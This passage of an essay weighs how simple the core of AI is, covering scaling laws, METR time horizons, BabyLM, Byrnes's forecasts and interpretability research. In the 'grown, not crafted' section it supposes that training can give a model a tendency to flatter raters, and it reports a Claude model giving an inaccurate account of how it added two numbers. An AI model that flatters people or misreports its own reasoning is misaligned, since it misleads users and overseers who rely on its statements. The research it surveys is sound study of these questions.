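In 2022, the DeepMind team recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter for a fixed amount of computation. Developers now use far more. The flagship was pre-trained on about 640 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, and a related seven-billion-parameter model on more than 3,000. The recommendation minimizes the computation needed for training, but a small model needs less computation each time someone uses it, so training it for longer is worthwhile.

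Engineers also use scaling laws to choose training settings. The K2-Horizon team tried many step sizes on small networks and found that the best one shrank as the inverse square root of the number of parameters. They used this rule to set the step sizes for large networks. The team trained four of its models, from under four billion parameters to over 30 billion, on the same 22 trillion tokens. When they divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided.

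The same procedure kept working as networks grew by many orders of magnitude, and nobody had to discover a new mechanism for each improvement in prediction. This is important evidence for the simple-core hypothesis. But the formula describes only the loss, not which abilities appear at a given loss. It also leaves out training on rewards and the computation a model uses to reason before it answers, both of which developers have scaled up since 2022.

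### What the models can do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

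A doubling every 3.6 months is a factor of ten per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reward training took up a sizable share of the computation. The pace had not slowed by November.

The models do less well on tasks where nobody can check the answer mechanically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

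### Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen did not believe that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. Whether he was right depends on what counts as the program:

| What counts | Size | Under a thousand lines? |
|---|---|---|
| The learning procedure alone | 200 lines | yes |
| The software that runs it at full scale | 17 repositories, plus the libraries they call | no |
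| The finished network | 758 gigabytes | no |
| The procedure and its training data | 21.6 terabytes | no |

The first row leaves out some parts of a modern system. The router, the improved attention layers and the update rule for reward training would probably take a few dozen lines each, so the total should stay well under a thousand. That total excludes the programs that check answers, and the one for mathematics, Lean, is far longer than a thousand lines.

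Nielsen's treatment of the brain supports the first row. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* he estimates the complexity of the brain's design from the genome. He mentions upbringing and nutrition only as conditions that a child needs, and doesn't add the contents of a child's education to the total. By the same standard, neither a model's training text nor the chips that make the program fast should count.

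By this count, the forecast depends on whether the resulting systems are intelligent rather than on length. To be intelligent in his sense, they must match or exceed human thinking. In late 2026 they are better than nearly everyone at mathematics but worse than METR's staff at designing tests, so his forecast holds only in part. He also doubted that an easily described neural network could implement artificial intelligence, and the transformer is at least easy to describe.

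A reader who requires a program to become intelligent from its code alone can still side with Nielsen, because no such program exists for general intelligence. But people also need more than what they are born with to become mathematicians.

### Was the intelligence already in the text?

The success of short programs does not prove that intelligence is simple. One objection is that the people who wrote the training text did the hard part. They already had the concepts and had worked out the arguments, and the model only imitates them.

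The text supplies nearly all of a model's factual knowledge, but a program cannot look up what comes next. The flagship's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10^16 different three-token sequences, more than 900 times the number of tokens it was trained on. A table of counts, like the one that nearly matched Karpathy's network on names, would therefore be mostly empty even for sequences of three tokens, and a normal question is much longer. The learner has to find patterns that also hold in sentences nobody has written before, and the text supplies those patterns only in the sense that a capable learner can find them there.

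Reward training weakens the objection further, since it can favour answers that appear nowhere in the training text.

The objection remains strong against the bolder claim that a short program could have developed general intelligence without people. AlphaZero learned to play board games without human examples, but every strong general system so far was first trained on human writing. These systems show that a simple procedure can acquire general abilities from a civilization's records. They don't show how simple a procedure could be and still produce such records.

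### How much of the engineering matters

Production systems also need a great deal of work that Karpathy's file leaves out. Some of it keeps training running. Near step 200,520 of the flagship's first phase, the loss kept jumping, and the monitoring system restarted the run from the same checkpoint more than forty times before rolling back to an earlier checkpoint let training continue past that point. Other work reduces computation. One of the smaller K2-Horizon models uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as a conventional model trained on the same text, and scores only 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four standard tests.

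Work of this kind lets a design run on affordable hardware while adding little to what a person must know to describe it. The best settings are often just a few numbers, but finding them is expensive, and Karpathy warns that a wrong detail at full scale can waste millions of dollars of computation. The short program was also hard to find. Karpathy describes his file as the result of a decade of trying to simplify language models. In 2015, according to *Microgpt.dev*, he published an even shorter text predictor of about 112 lines. It used an older kind of network that reads text strictly in order, so it could not make good use of thousands of chips working in parallel. No one could have told from length alone which design would lead to modern systems.

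Another part of the engineering is much worse for the simple-core hypothesis. The flagship's makers built separate sets of practice tasks for web search, browsing, handling files, using tools, writing software and reading long documents. For the last stage, they trained five specialists, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to admit ignorance). They then merged the specialists' weights into one model. The merge took only a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains.

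The learning rule was much the same in each case, so this isn't Minsky's society of different mechanisms. But people had to decide which abilities to teach and build an environment for practising each one. An office worker can usually work out an unfamiliar program in an afternoon, without anyone first preparing thousands of exercises. If models keep needing new practice environments for each kind of work, the simple learning rule is only part of what makes them capable.

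### A child's hundred million words

Children learn language from far fewer words. The researchers who run the BabyLM challenge estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. If a token averages three quarters of a word, the flagship model was trained on about 13 trillion words, or 130,000 times as many.

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests. Some of these tests cover grammar, for instance by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one that is nearly the same. In the 2024 round, the best entry combined two standard training methods, filling in missing words and predicting the next word. The organizers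 found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, so models made up for much of the missing data by going over the same words many times.

A language model can therefore learn much of English grammar from a small amount of text. But no one has trained a general assistant on so little, and no BabyLM model can do a day's programming work.

Children may have two advantages over the models. One is their other senses. By Smith's estimate, the eyes alone take in over twenty times as much data in a lifetime as the flagship's makers released. Sight can't be the main explanation for language, though, since blind children also learn to speak. The other advantage is a brain that evolution has already shaped. If that brain has built-in knowledge of language, the human design is less simple than it looks. If it instead has a better general learning rule, then a method that needs much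 less data than today's is still to be discovered.

### Byrnes's missing core

Byrnes takes the second view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is again the small genome and the roughly uniform cortex. He thinks researchers make up for the missing core with vast amounts of computation and a vast amount of work on each new skill.

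He illustrates the difference with deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to learn from and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model whose training data contained no grammatical language would never produce any. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Nicaraguan children could communicate with each other. A deaf child alone among hearing people usually develops only a limited system of gestures. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel gave simulated agents a channel for sending symbols and tasks that required cooperation, and the agents developed a code with some structure. The code was far simpler than a human language, but the experiment shows that networks can invent signals when they have partners and a reason to communicate.

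His forecasts are specific:

- A system with the core would need about one gaming graphics card to reach human level, for training as well as for use.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly everything, would take 0 to 30 person-years of work.
- Language models will never get there, whatever developers add to them.

Byrnes expects the new method to use a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of the flagship's training computation is about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which a card performing 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in nine months.

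The second claim does not include the work of finding the core, which Byrnes expects to be most of the difficulty. He compares progress after that point to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes conceded that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but mentioned wheels on suitcases, which people could have thought of much earlier. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and wrote that everyone can fail for a long time to solve a problem that has an elegant solution.

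The example has since become awkward for his argument. A long search did end suddenly, as he said it could, but even the shortened proof is very long, and a language model found most of it. Byrnes had written that language models' abilities come almost entirely from imitating people, with existing human knowledge as a natural limit, but in mathematics, at least, they have now passed that limit.

He also expected language models to remain research aids like a search engine or a programming library. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.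 If the estimate is even roughly right, these systems already matter much more to research than a programming library does.

Other results since then fit Byrnes's view better. His test of general intelligence was whether an AI could start a company by itself and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, and nobody has reported one that did. He would also expect the weak results on METR's judgment tasks and the need for separate practice grounds.

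Byrnes still held the forecast in July 2026, when he added a note to the post citing a later essay on the common belief that language models have improved through a long series of small algorithmic advances. He considers that belief somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he argues, it reflects the models' dependence on data and computation, so a brain-like method would not need the same long series.

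No one can test Byrnes's estimates of what the algorithm would require, because no one has the algorithm. The brain is good evidence that a learner can manage with far fewer words and far less power than current models. The evidence that a single graphics card would be enough is much weaker, because it rests on Byrnes's own views about which computations the brain performs. His estimate of 30 person-years assumes that the core is simple, which is the point in dispute, and the genome has room for a good deal of complexity. His confidence that language models will fail has less support than it did in 2025, and the post gives no argument for it.

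### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use the phrase "grown, not crafted" for AI systems of this kind. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to natural selection. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing about winter, because ancestors with a slight urge to hide food survived more often. Training similarly strengthens whatever improves the current score. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, a model may acquire a general tendency to flatter, though its developers wanted it to help. Developers force the model to find structures that produce the right behaviour, but "we don't know what those structures and strategies are".

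The comparison is limited because evolution can't read a genome, while developers can choose the training data, look inside the network at any stage and start again. Yudkowsky and Soares are still right that knowing the recipe is different from understanding the product. Karpathy understands every line of his program, but he can't tell from those lines what the two-thousandth parameter will do after training. The problem is far worse with 379 billion parameters. Turing had expected the teacher of a child machine to know similarly little about what was happening inside it.

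Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, reply that people can examine a grown thing afterwards, as biologists do. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They found that it turned each number into angles on a few circles and combined them with a rule from school trigonometry:

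cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. It failed when the researchers deleted the components for those circles, but deleting the rest did no harm.

Large models are harder to understand. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Part of the network first represented Texas, and this led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers could tell that this account was wrong only because they had looked inside the network.

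Other research studies how the networks develop during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows several models of up to seven billion parameters through 32 checkpoints each, to find out how the part that turns internal activity into words develops. K2-Horizon's makers released 380 checkpoints, which allow the same kind of work on larger models.

This is good evidence that grown networks can be understood, but so far it covers only a small part of them. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of the network's activity. What researchers have found looks more like a large collection of particular methods than one principle. A short learning procedure produced something close to Minsky's society of mind, with, for example, one path for the size of a sum and another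 for its last digit.
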